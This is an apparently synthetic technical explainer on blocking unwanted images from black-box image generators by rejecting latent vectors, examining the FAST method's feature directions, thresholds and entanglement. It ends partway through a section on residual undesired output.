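# Blocking unwanted images from black-box generative models by intervening in latent space

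## What does it mean to block the outputs of a model one cannot open?

An image generator is a program that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Researchers call the list a latent vector, and the space of all such lists the latent space. Different vectors give different pictures, some of which may be unwanted, such as an explicit scene, a real person's face, or a hat when a client asked for bare heads. One way to prevent these is to change the generator, either by retraining it on other data or by adjusting its weights, the numbers set by training. Someone who rents the generator from another firm can't do either, but may still control the random numbers, and can discard, alter or redraw the ones that lead to unwanted pictures.

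### The generator as a function

A generator is a function $G$ that takes a latent vector $z$ and returns an image $x = G(z)$. The entries of $z$ are usually independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. *FAST* (Panda and AP, 2023), which introduced filtering of this kind for closed models, used a face generator that takes 512 such numbers and returns a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers. Nearly all the variety among its faces comes from those 512 inputs. Many newer generators also take a written prompt.

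Because $z$ is random, the image $G(z)$ is random too, and its distribution $p_G$ describes how often the generator makes each kind of image. Three families of model define a function like $G$ in different ways.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) consist of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator makes images from latent vectors, while a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a given image is real. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, build the training objective from two averages, one over real images $x$ and one over latent vectors $z$:

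$$V(D, G) = \underset{x}{\operatorname{mean}}\, \log D(x) \;+\; \underset{z}{\operatorname{mean}}\, \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr).$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it, which pushes generated images to look more like real ones. Developers then normally discard the discriminator. The generator alone turns each vector into an image in a single pass.

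A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps an image to a distribution over latent vectors, and a decoder, which maps a latent vector back to an image. It is trained to reconstruct images faithfully while keeping the encoded vectors close to a normal distribution. After training, the decoder can therefore serve as a generator by decoding new vectors drawn from that normal distribution.

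Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it in steps. A network estimates what to remove at each step, and one image often takes tens to hundreds of runs of the network, according to the review *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026). Many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture. The *Diffusers documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used software library calls the compressed arrays "latents" and describes how a VAE decodes the last of them into pixels. "Latent" can therefore refer to the noise at the start or the half-finished picture at any later step. The latent vector that corresponds to $z$ above is the starting noise.

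### The goal

Call the set of all images that show the unwanted feature the undesired set, $U$. A blocked generator should never output a member of $U$, and it should otherwise behave as before. That second condition is easy to forget. A generator that returns the same hatless portrait every time has stopped making hats, and it is useless. The goal is therefore a distribution, the generator's own output restricted to everything outside $U$:

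$$p^*(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_G(x)}{1 - p_G(U)} & \text{if } x \notin U,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } x \in U.\end{cases}$$

Here $p_G(U)$ is the share of outputs that show the feature. If 5% of a generator's faces wear hats, the target contains no hats and makes every hatless face 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely as before. The proportions among hatless faces do not change, so a mechanism that removes the hats but also removes half of the older men does not match the target.

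Latent intervention relies on restating the same goal in latent space. Let $Z_U$ be the set of latent vectors that $G$ turns into members of $U$. If we draw vectors from the usual normal distribution, discard those in $Z_U$, and feed the rest to $G$, the images follow $p^*$ exactly. We can do this without looking inside $G$, but we need to know which vectors belong to $Z_U$. That region is unknown and may have a complicated shape in hundreds of dimensions. Practical methods therefore replace it with a crude approximation that can be estimated from a few examples, such as a single direction along which the feature becomes more likely.

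Most of the literature aims instead for the distribution of real data outside the undesired set. Panda and AP do this, as do Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, who change the weights of a GAN to keep it from producing certain images. That target is sensible for someone who can retrain a model on its data, but an outsider can't reach it, because discarding vectors can only remove some of what the generator already makes. As Chen and colleagues note, GANs often fail to produce some kinds of picture that were in their training data, and no filter can restore them. The generator's own distribution is therefore the fairer standard for an outsider.

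The goal also concerns outputs, not training data. Kong and Chaudhuri point out that an undesired image, such as a blurred one, may be an artefact of the model with no counterpart in the data.

Kong and Chaudhuri allow the undesired set $U$ to be specified by a fixed collection of samples, a yes-or-no test of validity, or a classifier (a program that estimates the probability that an image has some property) with a cutoff. Panda and AP have in mind users who provide less information, marking only a few generated images as showing the unwanted feature and a few as free of it. These users never define $U$ explicitly, so the method has to infer its extent from the marks.

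### Places to intervene

Between the request and the delivered picture there are four places to act:

- **The prompt.** Where the generator takes text, one can refuse or reword a request before it arrives.
- **The latent vector.** One can control which random numbers enter the generator.
- **The weights.** One can alter the generator so that the same inputs give different pictures.
- **The finished image.** One can inspect each picture and withhold the bad ones.

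A blocking method can also *reject*, *move* or *resample* the latent vector. Rejecting means discarding a vector that looks likely to give an undesired image. Moving means shifting the vector to a nearby point that gives a similar image without the undesired feature. Resampling means drawing a new vector, usually from a distribution reshaped to avoid the undesired region.

Current work on safety for text-to-image models uses much the same categories. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) divides methods into guardrails on the input or output, changes to the weights, and steering during generation with the weights left alone. Steering usually acts on the unfinished image at every step, so it requires access to the generation loop, while controlling the starting vector requires less access.

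Controls applied outside a model's weights leave the generator unchanged. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for suppressing what generative models have learned, describes this as a drawback of methods that work under restricted access, because the unwanted content may remain available to anyone who gets around the control.

### Levels of access

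What the provider makes available determines which of these interventions a user can carry out. Each row of the table includes everything the user can do in the rows above it.

| What the user has | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Finished images only | Rewording the prompt, if there is one; checking images and discarding some |
| Images plus a seed | Reusing seeds that gave acceptable images, avoiding seeds that did not |
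| Images plus a latent vector the user can see | Learning which vectors go with the feature; rejecting by vector once the image exists |
| Images plus a latent vector the user can choose | Rejecting before the generator runs; moving; resampling |
| Full weights | Fine-tuning (further training on a small scale) and direct editing; full retraining if the training data are also at hand |

A seed is an integer that starts the provider's random-number routine, so the same seed with the same settings gives the same picture. It identifies a latent vector without revealing the vector's coordinates. Even consecutive seeds, such as 1337 and 1338, produce unrelated noise. A user who can't rerun the provider's routine therefore can't measure how close two seeds' vectors are, or move a short distance from one picture to a similar one.

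Seeing a latent vector is also different from choosing it, and researchers have not distinguished the two consistently. The usual vocabulary comes from studies of privacy attacks, in which an attacker tries to learn about a model's training data. Chen and colleagues define a "full black-box" attacker as one who receives generated samples but cannot supply any input, and a "partial black-box" attacker as one who also knows the latent vector behind each sample. In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021), the partial black-box attacker can choose the vector. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (2025), a later survey, extends the partial category to include an attacker who holds some of the real training data.

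"Black box" without a qualifier is vaguer still, and it often covers models whose latent vector the user can choose. Wang, Yu and Fritz (2020) put "black-box" in the title of *Hijack-GAN* and assume that the user can feed any vector to the generator and see the resulting image. They generated images from many vectors (200,000 samples for each attribute), labelled the images with a classifier, and trained a small network to predict the labels from the vectors. They then used that network to find which way to move a vector in order to add eyeglasses or change a smile. They didn't use the GAN's weights, but they needed to be able to choose $z$ freely.

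Panda and AP describe a setting where the model's weights, architecture and training data are all hidden, but their method starts by finding the latent vector of every image the user has marked. In one variant, this vector is the generator's own input, and they write the step as applying the inverse function $G^{-1}$. A user has no direct way to compute the inverse of a hidden generator, so in practice this variant needs a record of the vector that produced each image. The other variant trains an inverter, a separate network that maps a finished image to a vector in a learned space. This could work without the original vectors if the user can collect enough outputs to train the inverter, but the filter could then check images only after they have been generated.

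Commercial services do not reliably let users set even a seed. OpenAI's *Create image*, the reference page for its image service, lists settings for the prompt, size, quality and strictness of moderation, but none for a seed or noise. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [pro] Preview* documents a hosted image model that does accept a seed. To supply the noise itself, a user generally has to run the model or persuade whoever runs it to accept noise as an input. Some pipelines in Hugging Face's library have an optional argument for noise that the user has already generated. However, someone who runs the library on their own machine already has the weights and could intervene in them instead.

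Latent intervention therefore applies in fewer cases than the phrase "black-box" suggests. It suits a provider that keeps its model's weights secret but exposes the latent vector. Chen and colleagues considered that arrangement practical in 2019 because it lets a company keep ownership of its model while customers adjust image properties, as in face editing.

### Who would use it, and on which models

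The typical user would be a firm that builds a product on another firm's generator. Suppose such a firm sells synthetic portraits, and a client wants none with hats. The firm cannot retrain the model and has no labelled collection of hat images, but an employee can look through some output and mark the offending pictures. Panda and AP designed their method for fewer than 100 marked images, and their main experiments used 20 undesired and 20 acceptable samples. (They call the undesired images "negative", the opposite of Wang and colleagues, who call images that show a feature "positive".) Forty pictures are few for training an image classifier, but Panda and AP assume that the latent space already groups similar pictures together, so a handful of examples is more useful there. They cite offensive and harmful output and privacy law, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation,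 as reasons for blocking images.

Kong and Chaudhuri's objection to filters in general is that a developer that gives a third party its model and a filter cannot make the third party use the filter. This is a serious problem for the developer but much less of one for the portrait company, which installs the filter for its own benefit and has no reason to switch it off. The company must still prevent its customers from controlling the latent vector, or they could pass any vector they liked straight to the generator.

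The founding experiments used GANs. Panda and AP tested DC-GAN, an early design that they used to make handwritten digits, and StyleGAN2, which made the faces. Neither takes a prompt. Most image services of 2026 use other kinds of model. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models*, the shift came after 2020, when diffusion models soon passed GANs in quality and diversity. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes hybrids as a prominent part of the frontier. In a hybrid, one model plans the picture as a sequence of tokens (small coded units, like the word pieces in a language model), and a diffusion model or a related type called a flow model renders the pixels. The commercial model FLUX.2 [pro] is a flow model, according to Runware's *FLUX.2 [pro]*, a reseller's product page.

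In a GAN without a prompt, a single input vector determines nearly everything about the image, so it is a natural place to look for an unwanted feature such as a hat. In a text-to-image system, the prompt determines much of the content, so the noise determines less. Panda and AP expected their method to need changes for diffusion models, because these form an image over many steps and the starting vector may determine few of its recognisable features.

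## How can an unwanted feature be found in latent space?

A user who has marked some pictures as undesired and others as acceptable must turn those marks into a rule about latent vectors. The usual approach looks for a feature direction, a vector $d$ in latent space along which the feature becomes more likely. Every latent vector $z$ then has a projection score, its inner product with $d$ divided by the length of $d$:

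$$s(z)=\frac{z^\top d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

Images with hats should score higher than images with bare heads. This only works if a single direction in latent space can describe something as visually complicated as a hat.

### Evidence that features have directions

The idea comes from vector arithmetic. Radford, Metz and Chintala, who introduced DC-GAN in 2015, averaged the latent vectors of images with a feature, did the same for images without it, and subtracted the second average from the first. If features lie along directions in latent space, adding the difference for glasses to the vector of a face without glasses should give a similar face with glasses.

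Shen, Gu and colleagues instead treated the problem as classification. In their 2020 work on face editing, InterFaceGAN, they trained a predictor on latent vectors labelled by feature. The simplest predictor is a hyperplane, a flat boundary that splits the space in two, with the feature on one side. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, its normal, is the feature direction.

Moon, Cho and Kim (2024) tested such a direction in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*. They computed the average difference for a StyleGAN trained on face photographs. When a vector's projection score was high, they moved it back along the direction and trained a copy of the generator to produce the resulting picture instead of the original. The share of images with hats fell from 2.10% to 0.12%, and the share with glasses from 6.16% to 0.19%. Hats could only have become this rare in the copy's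 output if moving the vectors usually removed them, so the direction did follow the feature. One weakness is that the same classifier labelled the examples and counted the hats afterwards.

These results show that a flat boundary is a usable approximation for some features of faces, though the true boundary may not be flat.

### Two formulas for the direction

Write $u_1,\dots,u_n$ for the latent vectors of the undesired samples and $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for those of the acceptable samples. Panda and AP offer two formulas. One is the mean difference, which is Radford's subtraction:

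$$d_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i .$$

The other uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that picks the hyperplane with the widest empty margin between the two groups, usually with some tolerance for points on the wrong side. The direction is the hyperplane's normal. In a linear SVM it has the form

$$d_{\text{SVM}}=\sum_{i}\alpha_i u_i-\sum_{j}\beta_j a_j,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=\sum_j\beta_j,$$

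with weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ that are never negative. The SVM normal is therefore also a difference between two averages, up to a scale factor, but the averages are weighted. Points on or inside the margin, the "support vectors", have positive weights, and points well clear of the boundary have zero weight. If all the weights are equal, the two formulas give the same direction.

The mean difference and the SVM give different directions when some examples are much more extreme than others. A vector far out on the hat side pulls the mean difference towards itself but has no effect on the SVM. A picture the user mislabelled tends to distort the SVM more than the mean difference, because its vector lies near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

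The mean difference and the SVM's normal also differ in a space where latent vectors vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose that the vectors are normally distributed with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that the true boundary is flat with normal $w$. With plenty of data, the mean difference points along $\Sigma w$, not along $w$. Take two dimensions with variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and a true normal at 45 degrees to both. The mean difference lies only about 6 degrees from the first axis, so it mostly measures position along the axis with the most variance. An SVM with enough data doesn't have this bias. In the generator's own input space every coordinate has variance 1, so $\Sigma w=w$ and the bias disappears.

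With few marked samples, the two formulas should give nearly the same result in that input space. A few dozen random vectors in hundreds of dimensions have almost the same length and are almost at right angles to one another, so they all lie close to the margin and get similar weights. The results of Panda and AP fit this. With 20 undesired and 20 acceptable samples, the two formulas' AUCs (the probability that an undesired sample scores higher than an acceptable one) differed by at most 0.02 in the input space and by up to 0.09 in the space of a trained inverter.

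### What forty pictures can reveal

A hyperplane can almost always split forty points in 512 dimensions perfectly, even if the points were labeled by coin toss. A clean split of the labeled samples is therefore no evidence that the direction will work on new ones.

A rough calculation shows how good the direction can be. Suppose that 5% of faces show the feature, that the true boundary is flat, and that the marked pictures are random members of their groups. The true means of the two groups then lie about 2.2 units apart. The averages of 20 vectors each are inexact, however, and each coordinate of their difference has an error variance of $1/20+1/20=0.1$. Over 512 coordinates the errors add up to a vector of typical length $\sqrt{51.2}\approx 7.2$. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is then about

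$$\frac{2.2}{\sqrt{2.2^2+7.2^2}}\approx 0.29,$$

which is an angle of 73 degrees, not far from a right angle. A direction that poor gives an AUC of about 0.68 on new samples.

The digit generator that Panda and AP tested has only 100 inputs, so less error accumulates. For a digit that makes up a tenth of the output, the same calculation predicts an AUC of about 0.78 with 20 marks in each group and 0.88 with 60. Using the mean difference, they measured 0.69 and 0.75 for the digit 5. These scores are fairly close to the predictions, but they are lower and improve more slowly as marks are added, which suggests that no flat boundary in the latent space cleanly separates the fives from the other digits.

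For bangs (a fringe of hair over the forehead), Panda and AP report a surprisingly high AUC of 0.90, well above 0.68, for a direction from 40 faces in what they describe as the generator's original latent space. The marked faces may not have been random. A classifier stood in for the user, and if it supplied only very clear examples, the two averages would lie further apart. StyleGAN2 also has a second latent space, and the vectors may have come from there.

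### StyleGAN's two latent spaces

StyleGAN and its successor StyleGAN2 generate an image in two steps. A mapping network first converts a random input vector $z$, from a space called $\mathcal Z$, into an intermediate vector $w$, in a space called $\mathcal W$. (This $w$ is unrelated to the normal above.) The rest of the generator then makes the image from $w$.

Vectors in $\mathcal Z$ follow a normal distribution that the designers fixed before training. The generator must still map that whole distribution to plausible faces if the training photographs contain almost no bearded women, which may bend the feature boundaries. Training determines the shape of $\mathcal W$, so it can leave rare combinations thinly populated and keep the boundaries straighter. Panda and AP cite evidence that features are easier to separate in $\mathcal W$, and Moon and colleagues used $\mathcal W$ to find their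 directions for StyleGAN.

Using $\mathcal W$ takes more access than using $\mathcal Z$. A user needs a copy of the mapping network, or a provider that returns the inner vector $w$ with each picture. Seeing $w$ is enough to score a sample and reject it, but moving $w$ to change the picture requires a provider that also accepts inner vectors as input. An ordinary service takes 512 random numbers and returns an image, and it neither returns nor accepts $w$.

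How widely FAST applies therefore depends partly on which latent space was used for the bangs result. Panda and AP define their "implicit" latent space as the domain of the original GAN. Read literally, this definition means $\mathcal Z$ for StyleGAN2, so someone who controls only the input numbers could use the method. If the vectors came from $\mathcal W$ instead, the high score would be easier to explain, but the method would require the provider to expose part of the model's internals.

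### Giving each picture its latent vector

Both formulas require the latent vector behind every marked image. A user who can see the vectors can save each one with its image, which is exact and requires no extra computation, but other users have only the images.

Recovering a vector from a finished picture is known as GAN inversion. One approach searches for the vector that best reproduces a given picture, adjusting it step by step until $G(z)$ matches. Another uses an inverter network $I$, as one variant of FAST does. The obvious way to train an inverter is to feed its answer back into the generator and penalise any difference from the original picture:

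$$L=\ell\bigl(\hat x,\,x\bigr),\qquad \hat x=G(I(x)).$$

This is a reconstruction loss. To reduce it by gradient descent, the training program must work out how a small change in the inverter's parameters $\phi$ would change the loss. By the chain rule, this is

$$\nabla_\phi L=\left(\frac{\partial I(x)}{\partial\phi}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat x}\,\ell(\hat x,x).$$

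The middle factor is how much each pixel changes with each entry of the latent vector, and computing it normally requires the generator's weights. Someone without the weights could estimate it by changing the entries slightly, one at a time, but with 512 entries that takes about 512 extra queries for every picture at every training step.

Panda and AP say they learn their inverter "via reconstruction loss", but don't specify whether gradients pass through the generator. If gradients do, the inverted variant of FAST breaks the paper's own assumption that the weights are hidden. The paper's background section suggests this reading, since it describes inverters as networks whose output lets the GAN rebuild the picture. Their definition would also fit an autoencoder, which compresses pictures and rebuilds them with its own decoder instead of the GAN. An outsider could train one from generated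 images alone.

An inverter can also be trained with queries only. The user draws many vectors $z_i$, asks the provider for the pictures $G(z_i)$, and trains the network to predict the vectors from the pictures:

$$\min_\phi\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\lVert I\bigl(G(z_i)\bigr)-z_i\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Training the inverter requires only examples from the generator, not gradients, so the generator's weights can stay hidden. The user needs to see or choose the vectors during training, but the trained inverter can then handle pictures whose vectors are unknown. If several vectors give nearly the same picture, this loss favours their mean, which may not reproduce the picture well. This averaging could help with filtering, because vector entries with no visible effect shrink towards zero in the prediction and so add less random error to the feature direction.

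A user who never sees a latent vector might instead copy the generator. In *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Hu and Pang (2021) trained copies of two GANs without knowing their architecture, and found the copies acceptable after about 50,000 generated pictures. The user could then pass gradients through the copy. But the copy's latent vectors do not correspond to the original's inputs, so the user cannot use it to learn which inputs to avoid. Since the user would also have the copy's weights, it might be better to edit the copy and stop using the service.

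### Making a few marks go further

Marks take time to collect mainly because unwanted features are often rare. In a user study by Moon and colleagues, 13 people each looked through 500 generated faces and picked out those with glasses, which took about five minutes. At the 2.10% rate they measured for hats, finding 20 hats would require looking at roughly 950 faces, which would take about ten minutes at the same pace. The search also produces hundreds of acceptable images, since Moon and colleagues treat every unselected image as acceptable. The average of this group is therefore much more precise than an average based on 20 marks.

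Panda and AP use latent augmentation to add to the marked examples. They compute the mean and covariance of each marked group, fit a normal distribution to each, and sample 5,000 synthetic latent vectors to add to the real ones. They intend this to prevent overfitting to a small sample, but the synthetic vectors contain no new information about the feature. If a group has 20 real vectors, the average of the synthetic ones is almost the same as the average of those 20, so the mean difference hardly changes. Twenty vectors also vary in at most 19 dimensions, and the synthetic vectors vary only within those same dimensions. In the experiments with 20 marks in each group, augmentation changed the AUC of the mean difference by no more than 0.02.

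Adding synthetic points sometimes made the SVM worse. In the digit generator's input space, its AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.57 for fives and from 0.71 to 0.63 for eights, while its scores for faces barely changed. The likely reason is that thousands of synthetic points fill out the 19 dimensions of each group, so the widest-margin boundary tends to run parallel to all 38. The boundary's normal then loses any part of the feature that lies in those dimensions, which make up 38% of a 100-dimensional space but only 7% of a 512-dimensional one.

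The other aid is for users who mark only undesired pictures. Panda and AP average the undesired vectors to get $\bar u$ and compute each undesired vector's projection score along it. They then draw new vectors at random and treat them as acceptable if they score far below the lowest-scoring undesired vector, though they don't specify how far. With the digits 5 and 8 as undesired features, the pictures made from these acceptable vectors showed a good mixture of the other digits.

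Using $\bar u$ alone can work because the average of all latent vectors in the generator's input space is known to be zero. If the feature is rare, the average of the acceptable vectors is also close to zero, so $\bar u$ is already a fair estimate of the difference between the groups. Using it alone also avoids the random error in a second average of 20 vectors, which cuts the typical error in 512 dimensions from 7.2 to 5.1. Panda and AP point to higher recall (the share of undesired images rejected) when only undesired images are marked. For bangs, recall with the mean difference rose from 0.91 to 0.98. However, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.88, so the direction was no better and the extra recall probably came from a stricter cutoff.

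An inverter's space need not be centred on zero, so $\bar u$ may mostly describe what all the pictures have in common. For the digit 5 in that space, the SVM's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.70 when the method had to infer the acceptable samples. Inferring these samples also cannot correct an unrepresentative set of marked images. If all 20 images marked for hats show women, the average points towards women as well as hats, and the user has supplied no women without hats to cancel that out.

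### Entanglement

Even with unlimited marks, a direction may capture features other than the unwanted one. Panda and AP give the example of beards in CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs. Beards in these photographs are correlated with moustaches and being male, so a direction for beards can also capture moustaches and gender, and a filter built on it may reject clean-shaven men. They did not measure this effect, since their face experiments covered only bangs and hats.

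Moon and colleagues retrained a generator to remove glasses from its images, then had 13 participants each compare ten pairs of faces. Each pair was made from the same latent vector before and after retraining. On average, participants saw no change besides the glasses in 45% of pairs, one or two other changes in 43%, and more than two in 12%. Moon and colleagues attribute the other changes to age, because people with glasses in the training photographs were more often elderly. Some of the changes may instead have come from the retraining, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the direction.

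In the generator's input space, correlated features are entangled. Let $b$ and $g$ be directions of length 1 for "beard" and "male". When the latent vectors follow the standard normal distribution, the correlation between the two projection scores equals $b^\top g$, the cosine of the angle between the directions. If the generator has learned to put beards on men, the scores must be correlated, so the directions cannot be perpendicular and even a perfect estimate of the beard direction would point partly towards men.

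The standard remedy is to subtract the part of the feature direction that lies along the correlated one:

$$d'=d-(d^\top g)\,g .$$

The new direction is perpendicular to $g$, so moving a vector along it leaves the gender score unchanged. With several correlated features, one has to subtract the projection onto the span of their directions. Subtracting the projection onto each direction in turn can bring back a component that an earlier step removed, unless the directions are perpendicular.

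This works only as well as the estimate of $g$. By the earlier calculation, subtracting a gender direction estimated from 20 marks for men and 20 for women removes only about 5% of the true gender component. Removing half of it would take about 400 marks in each group. An existing gender classifier could supply those marks, but many features that correlate with beards have no such classifier. Users also can't correct for a correlation they haven't noticed.

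Subtraction is more useful for editing images than for rejecting samples. To remove a beard without changing the face's gender, it is better to move along $d'$ than $d$. When rejecting samples, however, gender is real evidence about beards. In the input space, a filter that uses $d'$ rejects the same share of women as of men, and if only men have beards, every woman it rejects is a mistake. A filter that uses $d$ accepts most women but may reject too many clean-shaven men. Using clean-shaven men as the acceptable samples removes most of the gender component from the mean difference without an estimate of $g$, but it has the same drawback for women as using $d'$.

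## How does a latent filter decide what to reject?

A feature direction gives every latent vector a projection score, but a filter also needs a cutoff. In FAST, short for Feature Aware Similarity Thresholding, Panda and AP set it at the average score of all the marked samples. With $n$ undesired vectors $u_i$ and $n$ acceptable vectors $a_i$, the threshold is

$$T=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[s(u_i)+s(a_i)\bigr].$$

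The filter rejects a new vector $z$ if $s(z)\ge T$ and keeps it otherwise. Because the two groups are the same size, $T$ lies halfway between their average scores.

Both parts of this rule are older than FAST. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) classified face photographs as smiling or not by taking the inner product of each encoded photograph with a "smile vector", and he did the same for 39 other attributes. With a GAN, this classifier was right about bangs for 90% of photographs, only slightly better than always answering "no bangs", which would be right for about 85% of that collection. In a 2023 preprint, Moon and colleagues combined the projection score with a threshold at the average score of the marked samples, and used the test to choose which outputs to remove by fine-tuning. Panda and AP apply the test to each new sample instead and leave the generator unchanged.

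### A worked example

For example, a two-dimensional latent space might contain two undesired samples at $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and two acceptable samples at $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The group averages are $(1.5,0.5)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$, so the mean difference is $d=(2,1)$, with length $\sqrt5\approx2.236$. The score of $(2,0)$ is $(2\cdot2+0\cdot1)/2.236=1.789$.

| Vector | Status | Score | Decision |
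|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,0)$ | marked undesired | 1.789 | |
| $(1,1)$ | marked undesired | 1.342 | |
| $(-1,0)$ | marked acceptable | −0.894 | |
| $(0,-1)$ | marked acceptable | −0.447 | |
| $(0.5,0.5)$ | new | 0.671 | reject |
| $(0.5,-1)$ | new | 0 | keep |

The four marked scores average 0.447, which is the threshold. The first new vector scores above it and the second below.

### The threshold determines how much the filter rejects

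In the generator's own input space, the projection score of a new vector follows a standard normal distribution, whatever the direction $d$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the filter rejects a share

$$R=1-\Phi(T)$$

of all samples. In the example, $T=0.447$ gives $R\approx33\%$.

A user therefore knows the rejection rate before generating any new images. The rate does not indicate whether the filter works, because a random direction would also reject a third of samples at that threshold.

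This formula doesn't work for StyleGAN's inner space $\mathcal W$ or for the output of an inverter, because neither has a fixed distribution. In both cases, the user has to score a large batch of new samples and count how many reach the threshold.

When the groups differ in size, the user should average each group's scores separately and set the threshold midway between the two averages. Suppose a user has looked through 950 faces and found 20 with hats. The average of all 950 scores would be close to zero, because the scores of random vectors average zero, and a threshold of zero would reject half of all images. Moon and colleagues had very unequal groups, but their description of the threshold doesn't make clear which calculation they used.

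### Is the midpoint a good choice?

Panda and AP do not derive the midpoint rule or compare it with alternatives, and the calculations below are not from their paper. The calculations start with a favourable case, in which the undesired vectors fill a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) that holds 10% of samples, and the user knows the half-space's direction and the average scores exactly.

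The boundary then lies at a score of 1.28. Undesired vectors have an average score of 1.755 and acceptable ones an average of −0.195, so the midpoint is 0.78. A filter with its threshold at the midpoint catches every undesired image, but it rejects about 22% of all samples when 10% would be enough. This means it wrongly rejects 13% of acceptable samples.

The midpoint is too low because the undesired scores cluster just above the boundary, while the acceptable ones extend far below it. The midpoint and the boundary coincide only when the feature appears in half of all samples. When the feature appears in 1% of samples, the midpoint rule rejects 9.4% of all samples, about nine in ten of them wrongly.

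However, a low threshold helps when the direction is inexact. The table compares an exact direction with one that is off by 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8), keeping the prevalence at 10%.

| Threshold | Share of all samples rejected | Exact: recall | Exact: false-rejection rate | 37° off: recall | 37° off: false-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 44% | 98% | 45% |
| 0.78 | 22% | 100% | 13% | 82% | 15% |
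| 1.28 | 10% | 100% | 0% | 56% | 5% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 50% | 0% | 35% | 2% |

With the inexact direction, a threshold of 1.28 misses almost half of the undesired images. The group averages move closer together, so the midpoint between them would fall to 0.62. With that midpoint as the threshold, the filter would catch 88% of undesired images and reject 20% of acceptable ones.

The half-space is also an assumption, though it has some theoretical support. A GAN's generator is continuous, so latent vectors near the border between two kinds of image tend to give poor pictures that belong to neither kind. A well-trained generator should therefore keep such borders small. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2022) cites a result that, among all regions holding a given share of normally distributed vectors, a half-space has the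 smallest border. For several equally common classes, such as the ten digits, the best division instead gives each class a cone with flat sides that meet at the origin.

Their experiments with GANs partly support this picture. A linear model predicted the digit from the latent vector with 90.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 65% to 71% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and about 30% or less with a hundred classes. The classifiers that labeled the photographs were unreliable, so they may have caused some of the errors.

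A single threshold along one direction can't match a cone-shaped region. If the ten digits divided the latent space ideally and the user knew the direction for fives exactly, the midpoint rule would catch about 98% of fives and reject 15% of other digits. Raising the threshold until the filter rejected only 10% of all samples would cut recall to about 72%. The midpoint rule's low threshold therefore compensates for the filter's poor fit to the region.

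StyleGAN's input space may fit the half-space assumption less well. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, found that adding a mapping network to a traditional generator made attributes much harder to separate with a hyperplane in $\mathcal Z$.

### Choosing a threshold from few marks

The average scores are also hard to estimate, because the direction is built from the marked vectors and so separates them better than it separates new ones. In the earlier example, the face generator has 512 inputs, hats appear in 5% of faces, and each group has 20 randomly chosen marked vectors. The marked vectors would average about 4.0 for faces with hats and about −3.5 for bare heads, which looks like perfect separation. New vectors would average only 0.6 for faces with hats and just under 0 for bare heads.

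The midpoint here is about 0.28. The filter would reject 39% of all samples but catch only 63% of the hats. Panda and AP measured much higher recall for bangs, probably for the same reasons that their AUC was so high.

In some of their other results, the threshold failed even though the direction was reasonably good. For the digit 5, the mean difference in the inverter's space had an AUC of 0.74, yet the filter caught only 11% of the fives. AUC does not depend on the threshold, and a lower threshold would have caught many more. Panda and AP don't explain why the midpoint ended up so high.

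It is safer to leave some marked samples out when computing the direction and use them only to choose the threshold. The user could set the threshold just below the lowest score of any undesired sample in this held-out set. Even if a filter with a threshold fixed beforehand catches all of 20 held-out undesired samples, the user can be 95% confident only that its recall is above about 86%.

Alternatively, the user can choose the share $R$ of samples to discard. In the input space, this requires the threshold $\Phi^{-1}(1-R)$. To remove a feature completely, $R$ must be at least as large as the feature's prevalence, and considerably larger if the direction is poor. For hats, which have a prevalence of 2.1%, the smallest sufficient $R$ corresponds to a threshold of 2.03. Under the same ideal conditions, the midpoint threshold would be 1.18 and the filter would discard 12% of samples.

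*Accelerating Antimicrobial Discovery with Controllable Deep Generative Models and Molecular Dynamics* (2020) fits a simple linear classifier for each attribute in an autoencoder's latent space, then uses rejection sampling to generate molecules with the desired attributes. An image filter could likewise replace a fixed cutoff with rejection sampling, keeping each vector with a probability that falls as its score rises. No region would be banned outright, so unusual but acceptable images with high scores would still sometimes appear. But if a higher score always means a higher chance of the undesired feature, a fixed cutoff catches more undesired images for the same number of rejections.

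### How many undesired images remain?

Recall describes what the filter does to undesired images, whereas a customer sees only the pictures that pass. Let $p$ be the prevalence of the feature before filtering, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the false-rejection rate. Undesired images that pass make up $p(1-r)$ of all samples, and acceptable images that pass make up $(1-p)(1-f)$. The undesired share of the output is therefore

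$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

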